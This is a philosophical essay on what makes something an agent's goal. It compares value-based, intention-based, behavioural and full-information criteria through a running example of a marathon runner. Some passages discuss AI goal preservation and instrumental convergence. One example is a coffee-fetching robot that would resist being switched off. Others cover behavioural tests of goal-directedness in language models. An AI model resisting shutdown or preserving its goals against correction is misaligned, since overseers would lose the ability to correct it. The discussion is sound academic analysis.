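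The traveller and the stranger remain a problem even for the technical term. Bostrom remarks that for an agent to have a set of motivations, they may need to be integrated with the way it makes decisions. The traveller's desire might pass this test, because he would presumably help the stranger if he had the chance. But the man's wish about his grandfather could never guide a decision, and the criterion still counts it as one of his final goals. To exclude it, the criterion would need a condition about action as well as one about valuing.

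The reply also makes it harder to say how well an agent is doing. A law student who fails her examination would not, strictly speaking, have failed to achieve any goal, and if she got into practice by another route, she would not have failed at anything she aimed at. Users of the technical term can say that she merely lost a means, but they then need a second standard to explain why she counts as having failed as soon as she got her result, before anyone knew whether she would practise law.

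## Can goals be defined by what an agent intends or does?

The intrinsic-value criterion leaves out Mara's marathon, which she trains for every week, and counts as a goal a man's wish about the past, which nobody can act on. Both errors suggest that having a goal has more to do with action than with valuing. One alternative defines a goal as something the agent has committed itself to bringing about. Another defines an agent's goals as whatever best explains and predicts its behaviour.

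### Intention as commitment

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intending to do something differs from wanting to do it, however strongly. Suppose Mara wants to run on Sunday morning and also wants to sleep late. She can weigh these desires against each other, but once she forms an intention to run, the matter is settled unless she has reason to reconsider it.

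Mara's intention then shapes her further thinking. It prompts her to work out the means, such as which route to take and what to eat beforehand. It also excludes options that conflict with it. If a friend suggests breakfast at the hour of the run, Mara can't simply add breakfast to her plans. Bratman thinks people need intentions because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. Their plans are usually partial, and they fill in the details as the time approaches.

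This suggests an *intention criterion*, on which something is an agent's goal if and only if the agent intends to bring it about. Running the marathon meets this criterion because Mara has decided to do it, works out how to prepare for it and turns down whatever would get in the way. It counts even though she wants to run it only for her health, because people intend means as well as ends. Hearing birdsong doesn't meet the criterion, since she has made no decision about it and never considers how to hear more of it.

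Some philosophers think theories like this give intention too large a role. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues that the main role in the theory of practical rationality should return to actions. A similar criterion for goals would make the marathon Mara's goal because she is already pursuing it. The two criteria give different results for someone who has firmly decided to apply for a job next year but has done nothing about it yet. Intention seems the better guide there, because her decision already affects which other offers she will consider.

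### Cohen and Levesque's formal version

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's picture into a logical theory in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), a paper in artificial intelligence. Their central notion is a *persistent goal*. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal when three conditions hold:

1. The agent believes that *p* is not true now.
2. The agent has chosen that *p* be true later, in the sense that *p* comes true in every future compatible with its choices.
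3. The agent will not give up this choice before it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

To intend an action is then to have a persistent goal of doing it, and of doing it knowingly rather than by accident.

The third condition would make Mara a fanatic, since she would have to keep training even after learning that it harms her health, because she would not have finished the marathon and finishing it would still be possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a version with an escape clause, which also lets the agent drop *p* if they stop believing some further claim *q*. For Mara, *p* is finishing the marathon and *q* is that training for it makes her healthier. The clause specifies what the marathon is for, much as calling it "subordinate to her health" does.

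Her health itself fits the definition less well. If Mara is healthy now and knows it, she fails the first condition, so being healthy is not a persistent goal of hers, even though she wants to stay healthy. We can restate the goal as being healthy at eighty, but the definition describes goals of achieving something, so maintaining something needs a separate clause.

The third condition is also a claim about the future. Suppose Mara loses interest in the sixth week without having learned anything new. Read literally, the definition implies that the marathon was never her persistent goal, even in the first week, when she got up at six every morning. What someone aims at today should not depend on whether their enthusiasm lasts, so it is better to read the condition as describing a present disposition to persist.

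### Side effects, doubtful prospects and hopeless wishes

Mara knows that training will wear out her shoes, but worn-out shoes are not one of her goals. The intention criterion also excludes them, because she doesn't work out how to wear them out and would happily buy a more durable pair. Bratman makes the point with two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber means to kill children in order to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber means to destroy a munitions plant and is certain that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Suppose each pilot thought of a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber would have to reject it because it conflicts with his plan, while Strategic Bomber could order it and leave his plan intact.

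Cohen and Levesque's definition separates side effects from goals differently. An agent keeps a persistent goal until he believes that he has achieved it or that he never can. Suppose a man has chosen to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings hurt. Every future he has chosen then includes pain. But if he learned of a painless method, he would drop the pain without believing either that he had suffered it or that he never could, so pain is not a persistent goal. This depends on his being able to change his mind about whether fillings hurt. If he could not, the pain would remain among his choices for as long as the filling did, and the definition would be much less able to distinguish the side effect from the goal.

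The intention criterion can handle a woman who has decided to learn Portuguese one day, but not when or how, because Bratman allows plans to be partial. Goals held without any plan are harder for it. A mathematician can have the goal of proving a theorem while having no idea how to prove it and little hope of succeeding. It is more natural to say that she intends to *try* to prove it than that she intends to prove it. Yet her goal is to prove the theorem, not merely to try, and if she tries and fails she has not achieved it.

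Bratman himself describes a case in which someone aims at something without intending it. A player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but shooting at both gives him the best chance of hitting one. Intending to hit each target would be irrational, because he knows he cannot carry out both intentions. But he is not playing irrationally, and nothing favours one target over the other. Bratman concludes that the player intends to hit neither, though he is trying to hit each. Each hit is surely one of his goals, so the intention criterion is too strong. People who apply for two jobs with the same starting date are in much the same position.

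Defining goals as what an agent intends is also too weak, because agents intend every small step toward their goals, just as they value those steps instrumentally. Mara intends to post her entry form, and the driver on the way to buy chocolate intends to take the car keys.

The criterion does better with wishes that nobody can act on. Suppose an old man cares most about his daughter's happiness, but she has cut off all contact and nothing he does can reach her. He can't intend that she be happy, because it isn't up to him. The same goes for the traveller who hopes that a stranger will succeed. The criterion classes these as hopes rather than goals, which matches how people talk, but a list of the old man's goals would then omit what he cares about most.

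Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal differently, as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. They define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On these definitions, the daughter's happiness can be one of the old man's goals, but not one that would put him in control. The difference is partly a choice of words, but the drawback of this choice is that "goal" no longer identifies what guides his conduct, which was one of the word's main uses.

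### Goals as explanations of behaviour

Daniel Dennett defines goals by their use in explaining and predicting behaviour, not by inner commitments. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. One who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will work as its maker designed it to. One who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, ascribes beliefs and goals to it, and predicts that it will do whatever would achieve those goals if the beliefs were true. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes Dennett on a chess-playing computer. He considers it a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since his definition requires only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them.

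Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts a criterion of this kind for a minimal sense of "goal". A system has a goal when ascribing it is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling what the system does. Chess programs qualify because it can help to think of one as trying to capture the opponent's queen. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid noxious substances. A table does not qualify because it never moves, nor does a pocket calculator, because it doesn't consistently seek out or maintain any state. Dung adds that these goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which an observer can pick out by taking the intentional stance.

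By this criterion, the marathon is one of Mara's goals, because knowing about it makes her early nights and Sunday runs much easier to predict. Birdsong is not a goal, or only barely, because knowing that she cares about it would help predict little except her choice between two similar flats. The old man's concern for his daughter might explain his sadness, but it doesn't predict any action to make her happy.

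Behaviour can also suggest a goal that the agent lacks. A man on holiday sets out for the shops and finds himself driving to his office, as he does every working day. Every turn he takes fits the goal of reaching the office, but he doesn't want to go there. Dung distinguishes *habitual control* from *goal-directed control*. Under habitual control, a system has learned which actions tend to turn out well in which situations and does not represent the outcomes they lead to. Under goal-directed control, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, calculates the expected value of each action and picks the best. The man's drive is habitual. Dung reserves a more demanding sense of goal-directedness for systems with goal-directed control, but to find out whether a system has it we need to know how it selects its actions, and the intentional stance was supposed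 to let us attribute goals without knowing that.

### A utility function for every policy

A bare behavioural criterion would say that an agent's goal is whatever its behaviour maximises. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, explains in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* why this has no content. Call a rule that gives an agent's action for every possible history a *policy*. For any policy whatever, define a utility function over histories and actions:

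U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step. Any other policy earns 0 wherever it departs from this one, so this policy perfectly maximises U.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it can either twitch or rest at each of three moments, which makes eight possible sequences. Under a utility function that gives one point per twitch, twitching three times scores 3 and every other sequence scores 2 or less, so the robot is a perfect maximiser. A robot that always rests is also a perfect maximiser, under a different utility function. Shah thinks it is hard to see the twitching robot as having any preferences at all.

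Some such function fits every policy, so learning that an agent maximises *some* utility function rules nothing out. The function doesn't help anyone predict the agent either, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent will do in every situation. Nor can it be used to judge how well the agent is doing. The man who walks north when the station is to the south scores 1 for each step he takes, so he is doing perfectly by this criterion, and no other agent can ever fail to achieve its goals either. The criterion is therefore useless for both predicting agents and judging their success, which are the two purposes of the notion of a goal.

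Shah's target is the argument that very intelligent artificial agents must be goal-directed because they will behave coherently. The construction doesn't defeat Dennett's criterion, which requires that ascribing a goal be *useful*, but the criterion then needs a standard for when an ascription is useful enough. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a test of whether a system's physical workings are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who sees only part of the state of the world.) Consistency is easy to achieve in a closely related framework. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system, not just a special class, has some interpretation in terms of belief-like and desire-like states, though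 it may be a trivial one.

Something must therefore limit which goals an observer may ascribe. Shah suggests that an agent that maximises an *explicitly represented* utility function will usually be goal-directed, because a function the agent must store has to be fairly simple. This is plausible, but it makes the criterion depend on the agent's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Other researchers have tried to set stricter criteria using behaviour alone.

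### What the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention *with which* an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

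The formal version compares the agent's actual policy π with an alternative π′. It looks for a set of outcomes *Y* such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when the outcomes in *Y* are held as they would be under π.

The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if no smaller set would be enough. This condition covers people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. The smallest set includes all three, but not the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive. A full statement adds a similar condition on the circumstances in which the agent causes the outcome.

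Suppose, for example, that Mara puts her chance of being healthy at 0.5 without training and 0.8 with it, so that training is worth 80 to her and not training 50. If we hold her health fixed at what it would be with training, not training is also worth 80, so she intends to be healthy. If we hold only the wear on her shoes fixed, not training is still worth 50, so she does not intend to wear them out.

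Suppose she also hears birdsong on her runs, worth 0.5, which she would not hear at home. Training is then worth 80.5. Holding her health fixed raises the value of the alternative only to 80, so the birdsong must be held fixed too before the alternative is as good as training. The definition therefore implies that she intends to hear the birds. If training also takes effort that counts as a loss of 1, it is worth only 79.5, holding her health fixed is enough, and the birdsong becomes a side effect. So whether a faint pleasure counts as intended can depend on whether the action was slightly tiresome in other ways.

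Ward and colleagues prove that, under this definition, an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that it believes would be the same whatever it did. This correctly excludes the stranger's success and the grandfather's suffering. But the definition also includes means, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, if each step is needed. Acquiring the beans is a trivial step, as in the case of the car keys, so the definition doesn't solve the problem of trivial steps.

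However, this version of the definition derives the agent's intentions from its utility function and beliefs, so it explains how valuing leads to intention and is not an alternative to defining goals by valuing. Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version, which does not require knowing the agent's utilities. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. The two versions agree for an agent that would choose optimally under every such guarantee and that switches policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

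Their best illustration is CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far right of each level. Other researchers had trained an artificial agent on these levels and then moved the coin. When they placed it directly in front of the agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Since guaranteeing that the agent would get the coin did not change its behaviour, Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, did change course. On the original levels, an observer could not have told from either agent's runs whether it was after the coin or the end of the level. The man on the north road presents the same puzzle, and one could solve it the same way, by telling him that the train is cancelled. The test also gives a sensible result for Shah's robot, which twitches whatever anyone guarantees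 and so intends nothing.

The behavioural test can mislead when the agent reacts to something other than the guaranteed outcome. Ward and colleagues tried it on the language model GPT-4. The model told a user who feared a heart attack to call for help, but gave advice about aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was coming, so by the test it intended the ambulance to be on its way. In another trial, it translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. It is much more likely that the added sentence made the request look dangerous. Observers can recognise such a case if they already know roughly what the agent is after, but the test was meant to reveal that.

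### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), make Dennett's idea of usefulness exact. They start with a utility function as a candidate explanation of an agent's policy. For each attainable level of expected utility, they find the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible, so the only assumption about the agent is how well it serves that utility function. They define the agent's goal-directedness as the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent does.

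Suppose the utility function for a single choice between two routes gives 1 to the hilly route and 0 to the flat one, and accuracy is measured by improvement on a coin toss. If Mara always takes the hills, the best model predicts her perfectly and she scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she takes them three times in four, the best model gives them a probability of 0.75 and she scores 1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.19 bits. If she takes each route half the time, the best model does no better than a coin toss and she scores 0. If she never takes the hills, she also scores 1 bit, because the measure in its simplest form ignores the difference between pursuing something and avoiding it.

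The measure improves on the bare criterion because it comes in degrees and a given utility function can score badly. But an observer has to choose beforehand which utility functions to test, for example by allowing only functions of a few features of the world, and the quality of the result depends on that choice. If Shah's function is among those tested, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score.

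More recent work applies behavioural measures to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures how fully a model uses its capabilities to pursue a goal it has been given. Task success alone does not measure this, because a model can fail through inability. The researchers therefore test each model on subtasks and use the results to estimate how well it could do on a larger task, which requires gathering information, making an effort and carrying out a plan. They then compare that estimate with the model's actual performance. If the subtasks imply that a model could score 80 on the larger task but it scores only 50, the shortfall suggests that it is not making full use of its abilities. The same score of 50 would show full use of its abilities if 50 were the most it could achieve.

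*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds probes of the agent's internal representations to behavioural tests. It starts with ordinary capability tests, then changes the environment in controlled ways and sets tasks with several goals, some of them instrumental or implicit, to see whether the agent keeps pursuing a goal despite the changes. Together, the tests and probes could in principle distinguish a habit from a goal, as in the case of the man who drives to his office.

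Both studies measure how consistently a system pursues a goal that the experimenter has set. For someone who wants to know how far to rely on a system, this may be more useful than knowing what makes something a goal. But it doesn't tell us what makes something a goal, and a person who scored badly might simply have other goals. For example, Mara could run a much faster marathon than she will, but she holds back because she is running for her health.

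### Does having a goal include a commitment to keep it?

Bratman's account of intention and Cohen and Levesque's both build in some persistence. In the literature on artificial agents, there is a related claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reply that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. They argue that an agent does not, by dropping a goal, fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

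Suppose that on Monday night Mara gives up her goal of running a marathon, and on Tuesday she skips the training it would have required. She never neglected the means to a goal she had at the time, because no training was due on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

This fits a common view on which means-rationality prohibits intending an end without intending what one believes is necessary for it. A person can meet this requirement by taking the means or by giving up the end. If Mara found that she could run the marathon only by selling her house, she could coherently drop the marathon. Whether she has good reason to drop a goal is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* likewise suggests that what an agent has reason to do will sometimes differ from what it would be coherent to do.

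The obvious objection is that keeping a goal is itself a means to achieving it. Suppose that on Monday someone offers Mara a pill that will remove her ambition to finish the marathon overnight. When she decides whether to swallow it, she still wants to finish, and she knows that she won't if she takes it. Southan, Ward and Semler reply that she fails to finish only after the goal has gone, when it is no longer a failure at anything she aims at. But the objection concerns her choice on Monday. Means-irrationality consists in not taking the means one believes necessary, and if Mara swallows the pill, she acts against a goal she still has. The argument therefore works for an agent that simply stops intending something, because it never neglects the means while it has the intention, but not for an agent that arranges to lose a goal it still has.

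Critics can go further and say that the argument mistakes what it is to have a goal. If Mara knows on Monday that finishing the marathon depends on her ambition surviving the night, but doesn't care whether it survives, one may doubt that finishing is really her goal. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung roughly takes a system's goals to be what motivates its behaviour or the states it wants to achieve. He gives the standard reasoning that an agent that changes its goal will probably get less of what it currently wants. On this view, resistance to losing a goal follows from wanting something and seeing that getting it depends on keeping the goal, so it doesn't require a separate commitment.

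Not all goals work like this. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still want to swim then. By their own standards, they would lose nothing if the desire faded first. A parent who wants their child to be safe, by contrast, would regard a pill that removed this desire as a danger to the child. Southan, Ward and Semler are right about goals like the swimmer's, where giving up the goal removes the whole point of achieving it. At the other extreme, *The Life-Goals Framework* defines a "life goal" partly by the agent's caring about preventing changes to it. That is a reasonable definition of an especially serious kind of goal, but it would exclude the swim and most weekend plans.

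Holton and O'Reilly, who study the psychology of commitment, observe that humans are notoriously reluctant to abandon goals. This reluctance doesn't show that persistence is part of having a goal. If having a goal meant keeping it whatever happened, psychologists would have nothing to discover here, and an agent that readily dropped its goals in the light of new evidence would never have had any. Mara would give up the marathon tomorrow if she learned that the training was harming her health, but running it is still her goal today.

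## Is a goal what an agent would significantly value with full information?

The intrinsic-value criterion excludes anything an agent wants only as a means. Criteria based on intention or behaviour allow means to be goals, including means that defeat their own purpose, such as the training that harms Mara's health. Under the *idealised criterion*, something is an agent's goal if and only if the agent would value it significantly if fully informed, whatever the agent currently thinks or does.

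### Applying the criterion

To apply the criterion, we start with the agent as she is, including everything she values for its own sake and how strongly. We then suppose that she has all the information that bears on her valuing and draws the conclusions that follow from it. The rest of her psychology stays fixed, so she doesn't also become kinder or more patient. Finally, we work out how much she would value each thing overall, both for its own sake and for what it leads to. Anything that reaches the threshold for "significantly" is one of her goals now, before she has learned any of this.

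Let I(*x*) be how much the agent values *x* for its own sake, and let *d*(*x*, *e*) be the true amount by which *x* changes the chance of some other thing *e*. The overall value of *x* is then

V(*x*) = I(*x*) + sum over all other things *e* of I(*e*) × *d*(*x*, *e*).

Suppose a law student values practising law at 50 for its own sake, and values nothing else more highly. Passing her examination would raise her chance of practising by 0.9, so passing is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. She is also taking an evening course that she believes will help her pass, but it follows an old syllabus and makes no difference, so it is worth 0. If the threshold for a goal is a hundredth of the value of what matters most to her, or 0.5, then practising law and passing the examination are goals of hers, but completing the course is not.

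The word "significantly" excludes faint likings, such as Mara's for birdsong, which she values at 0.5 when her threshold is 1. Adding a threshold to the intrinsic-value criterion would exclude them too, but that criterion would still leave out the examination, which the student values at 0 for its own sake. The idealised criterion includes the examination because it drops the word "intrinsically". It also excludes means that don't work. With full information, the chocolate-lover in Yudkowsky's example would have seen no point in taking the car keys once the earthquake struck.

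Some of the earlier difficulties remain. Trivial steps such as posting an entry form still count as goals, and the man who wishes that his grandfather had not suffered would presumably still wish this if he had full information.

### Sidgwick and Brandt on informed desire

Philosophers developed formulas of this kind to explain what is good for a person, or what is valuable, rather than what a person's goals are. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to two intuitions, that a person's good must be connected with what motivates them and that our motivations are better when we know the facts. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the related thought that we could judge our options well if we knew enough about what it would be like to live each of our possible lives.

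In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick begins with a view he finds in Hobbes, that a man calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick considers only what a man desires for its own sake, and for himself rather than for others. Even so, a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because he foresees the after-effects without feeling them in advance. He may also get just what he wanted and find it worthless. Sidgwick concludes that actual desire shows only what seems good, and that what is really desirable is what a person would desire if he thought he could attain it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what attaining it would be like.

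Something can live up to expectations and still be a bad choice because of its consequences. Sidgwick therefore considers an account on which what is good for a man overall is whatever he would "now desire and seek" if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and fully realised them in imagination. The account relies on what he would want at the time of choosing, rather than on whether he ever regrets the choice, because some conduct alters people's desires for the worse. Sidgwick points out that a man might live and die like "a contented pig" without regretting anything.

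Sidgwick accepts this as an intelligible account of "good" that relies only on actual or hypothetical facts. But he thinks it is closer to common sense to include a requirement of reason. On that view, a person's ultimate good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they had only their own existence to consider.

Richard Brandt replaced Sidgwick's perfect foresight with a procedure that a person could at least begin to carry out. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that Brandt wanted to define "good" as "rational to desire", meaning what a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". The patient repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant information available from the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. The reflection is "value-free", so nobody tells the patient what to want. The repetition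 is meant for people like Sidgwick's drinker, who already knows that the champagne will make him ill but has not taken it in.

Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only established facts, whereas Sidgwick requires perfect information. The difference matters for the man with an infected wound in 1500. Nobody then had any evidence about penicillin, so he could have undergone cognitive psychotherapy for years without coming to want it, even though he would have wanted it at once with full information.

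### Railton's ideal advisor

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) distinguishes the person who has the information from the person who needs the help. In its example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better, although he would find them distasteful.

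Railton imagines an improved version of Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning about means. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, or more generally to seek, if Lonnie-Plus were in Lonnie's actual condition. Lonnie-Plus would want to drink clear fluids in Lonnie's place, so Lonnie has what Railton calls an *objective interest* in them. In general, something is non-morally good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of their objective interests.

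Railton holds that facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration, his tastes and the effects of various drinks, give him an interest in drinking the fluids. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of him, would want him to drink them, so Lonnie-Plus's wanting this isn't what makes the fluids good for Lonnie. The analysis covers means as well as ends. Something is *intrinsically* good for a person if it is in their objective interest without reference to any other objective interest. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, observes that health would be intrinsically good for Lonnie and the fluids only a means to it, but doubts that Railton can explain intrinsic interests in purely factual terms.

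### Lewis on what we are disposed to value

*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories that analyse value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude toward something under suitable conditions. In his contribution, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), Lewis starts from the schema that something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To complete the schema, he has to specify what valuing is, which category is right, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

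For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis's ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person vividly imagines what the thing would be like. How many people "we" includes in Lewis's account depends on how widely people share the disposition to value the thing under these conditions. In the extreme case, someone who calls a thing valuable speaks only for himself.

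A single agent's goals would correspond to this extreme case. But vivid imagining helps more with ends than with means. Mara can learn something about friendship by imagining it fully, but the supplement's only merit is that it raises her chance of being healthy by 0.2, which she has to know as a fact. Accepting Lewis's account of valuing could also change what counts as an agent's goal. The smoker who wishes his craving away may keep both the craving and the wish with full information. Smoking is then not his goal if valuing is desiring to desire, but it may be if a craving is enough for valuing, depending on how far the harm he now fully grasps outweighs the craving.

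### From a person's good to a person's goals

Some difficulties for these theories of value disappear when we use the same formula to define goals. Sidgwick set benevolent desires aside because he was looking for a person's own good, which may not include everything the person wants. The mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck would presumably still have wanted him to live if she had known everything. It would be strange to infer that dying for him was good for her, but natural to say that his survival was her goal.

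Railton concedes that some people's constitutions may give them objective interests in things that others find repulsive. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. Neither result is worrying in an account of goals, because cruel people can have cruel goals, and Mara would have had different goals if she had cared about different things.

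In other respects the formula suits a person's good better than it suits goals. Goodness comes in degrees, so Railton's advisor can rank things as better or worse for Lonnie, but a criterion for goals has to separate goals from everything else. The idealised criterion therefore needs the word "significantly", which is vague.

Sidgwick also points out that a prudent man suppresses his desires for things beyond his power, such as fine weather, without thinking those things any less good. This is a sound reason to ignore attainability when we ask what is good, but a poor one when we ask about goals, because a farmer who can't affect the weather doesn't have a mild spring as a goal, however much he would value one. A defender of the criterion could borrow the word "seek" from Sidgwick's account of good on the whole, and count something as a goal only if the informed agent would value and seek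 it. This would exclude the weather and the wish about the grandfather.

The change from good to goals matters most for explaining what people do. Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, who is in the same condition but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and we can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests better. Lonnie's interest in clear fluids helps to explain how he fares, but not why he orders milk. He orders it because he wants to feel better and craves milk, and that explanation would hold even if clear fluids were no use to him.

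Loeb's intuition that informed motivations are improvements is a good reason to base a person's good on those motivations. It is a weaker reason to base goals on them, because people have foolish goals as well as sensible ones. A defender of the idealised criterion has to rely more on the other use of goals, which is to set a standard for how well an agent is doing. By that standard, Lonnie does badly when he drinks the milk, even though he gets what he wanted.

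### For the informed agent or for the actual one?

A fully informed version of an agent could value something for his informed self or for the agent as he actually is, and the two have different needs. Railton points out that the informed person presumably wants no more information for himself, because he already has all there is, but he may still want his less informed self to have more.

A person's goals cannot be whatever their fully informed self would want for itself, because people can have the goal of finding something out. Suppose a man who grew up in an orphanage wants to find out who his parents were. His fully informed self would already know, so that self would have no use for a search of the archives. On this account, finding out about his parents could not be one of the man's goals. More generally, nobody could have the goal of finding out anything that full information includes,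 so a mathematician could not have the goal of discovering a proof.

The criterion should therefore treat the informed agent as an *ideal advisor*. Something is an agent's goal if and only if a fully informed version of the agent would value it significantly for the agent as he actually is. The advisor wants the man to search the archives because the man doesn't know what they contain.

Railton asks what the advisor would want *if he were about to be in his ignorant counterpart's position*. This makes the question one about the advisor's own prospects, so Railton doesn't have to assume that someone who knows so much would sympathize with someone who knows so little. Railton grants that the advisor may be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires completely when he answers, but treats this as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences can change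 the preferences they express.

Railton's formula concerns what the advisor would want the person to *want* or *seek*, which can differ from what the advisor would want the person to *have*. If a man can't sleep because he is trying so hard to, his advisor wants him to sleep but doesn't want him to seek sleep. Sleep is surely his goal, so the criterion should use what the advisor wants him to have. The added requirement that the informed agent would seek the thing would wrongly exclude the man's sleep, along with the farmer's weather.

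### Chances or outcomes?

It also matters whether the fully informed agent knows only the true chances or knows how things will turn out. Sidgwick's formula requires knowledge of outcomes, because the person accurately foresees all the consequences of every course open to him. Railton's analogy fits knowledge of chances better. He imagines someone who knows the laws of physics and all the relevant initial conditions, and is asked how likely a sample of uranium is to decay at a certain rate. If the process is truly random, even this person may be able to say only that the probability is one fifth. Railton uses the example to argue that the physical facts explain the informed judgement and not the reverse, but it also shows that someone could know all the laws and conditions without knowing the outcome.

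The choice makes a large difference to the value of means. Suppose a woman's house has a 0.01 chance of burning down this year. An uninsured fire would be a loss of 10,000 to her, on the scale of how much she values things, and a policy that covers the loss completely costs 20. If her advisor knows only the chances, the policy is worth

0.01 × 10,000 − 20 = 80.

To an advisor who knows the outcome, the policy is worth 10,000 − 20 = 9,980 if the woman's house will burn down, and −20 if it won't. If the advisor knows only the chances, its value is the probability-weighted average, 0.01 × 9,980 + 0.99 × (−20) = 80. But nobody who knew the outcome would value the policy at 80. In 99 years out of 100, being insured would not be one of the woman's goals, even if she had compared policies for weeks and chosen sensibly.

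The same holds for any means that may or may not be needed, such as a lifeboat or a spare key. When outcomes are known, each is worth either everything it could save or nothing, apart from its cost. A bad bet can also count as a goal if full information includes outcomes. Suppose that Mara's training has a 0.1 chance of making her healthy when she would otherwise have been ill, and a 0.2 chance of making her ill when she would otherwise have been healthy, so that it lowers her overall chance of health by 0.1, as the example requires. An advisor who knew that the training would make her healthy would value it at 100, so it would be one of her goals. Whether she had this goal today would depend on an outcome that nobody could find out until later.

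For goals, it is better to define full information as knowledge of the true chances than as knowledge of outcomes, because goals guide choices that agents make before they know the outcome. We don't think that someone made a mistake by insuring a house that never burned. Knowledge of outcomes may be appropriate for judging what turned out to be good for someone, since after a fire the woman can truly say that the policy was the best thing she ever bought.

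This definition works easily for uranium, but many of the chances people talk about reflect only their ignorance. A doctor may say that a remedy helps one patient in five because no one can yet tell which patients it will help. If something in a patient's blood already determines whether the remedy will work, an advisor with Railton's complete knowledge of the patient's body would know whether it will, and the chance of one in five would become 0 or 1. In a fully deterministic world, every chance would be 0 or 1, so knowing the chances would be the same as knowing the outcomes.

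One could keep the intermediate chances by giving the advisor only the best evidence available at the time, which is close to Brandt's standard. Insurance would then keep its value in a deterministic world, but penicillin would no longer count as something the man in 1500 would have wanted. This choice doesn't arise in Mara's case because her chances are, by stipulation, the true ones, like the uranium's.

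### The verdicts on Mara

Mara's advisor knows the true chances and values things for Mara as she actually is. The table uses her threshold of 1, a hundredth of the value she places on health.

| | Overall value with full information | Goal by the intrinsic-value criterion? | Goal by the idealised criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Birdsong | 0.5 | Yes | No |
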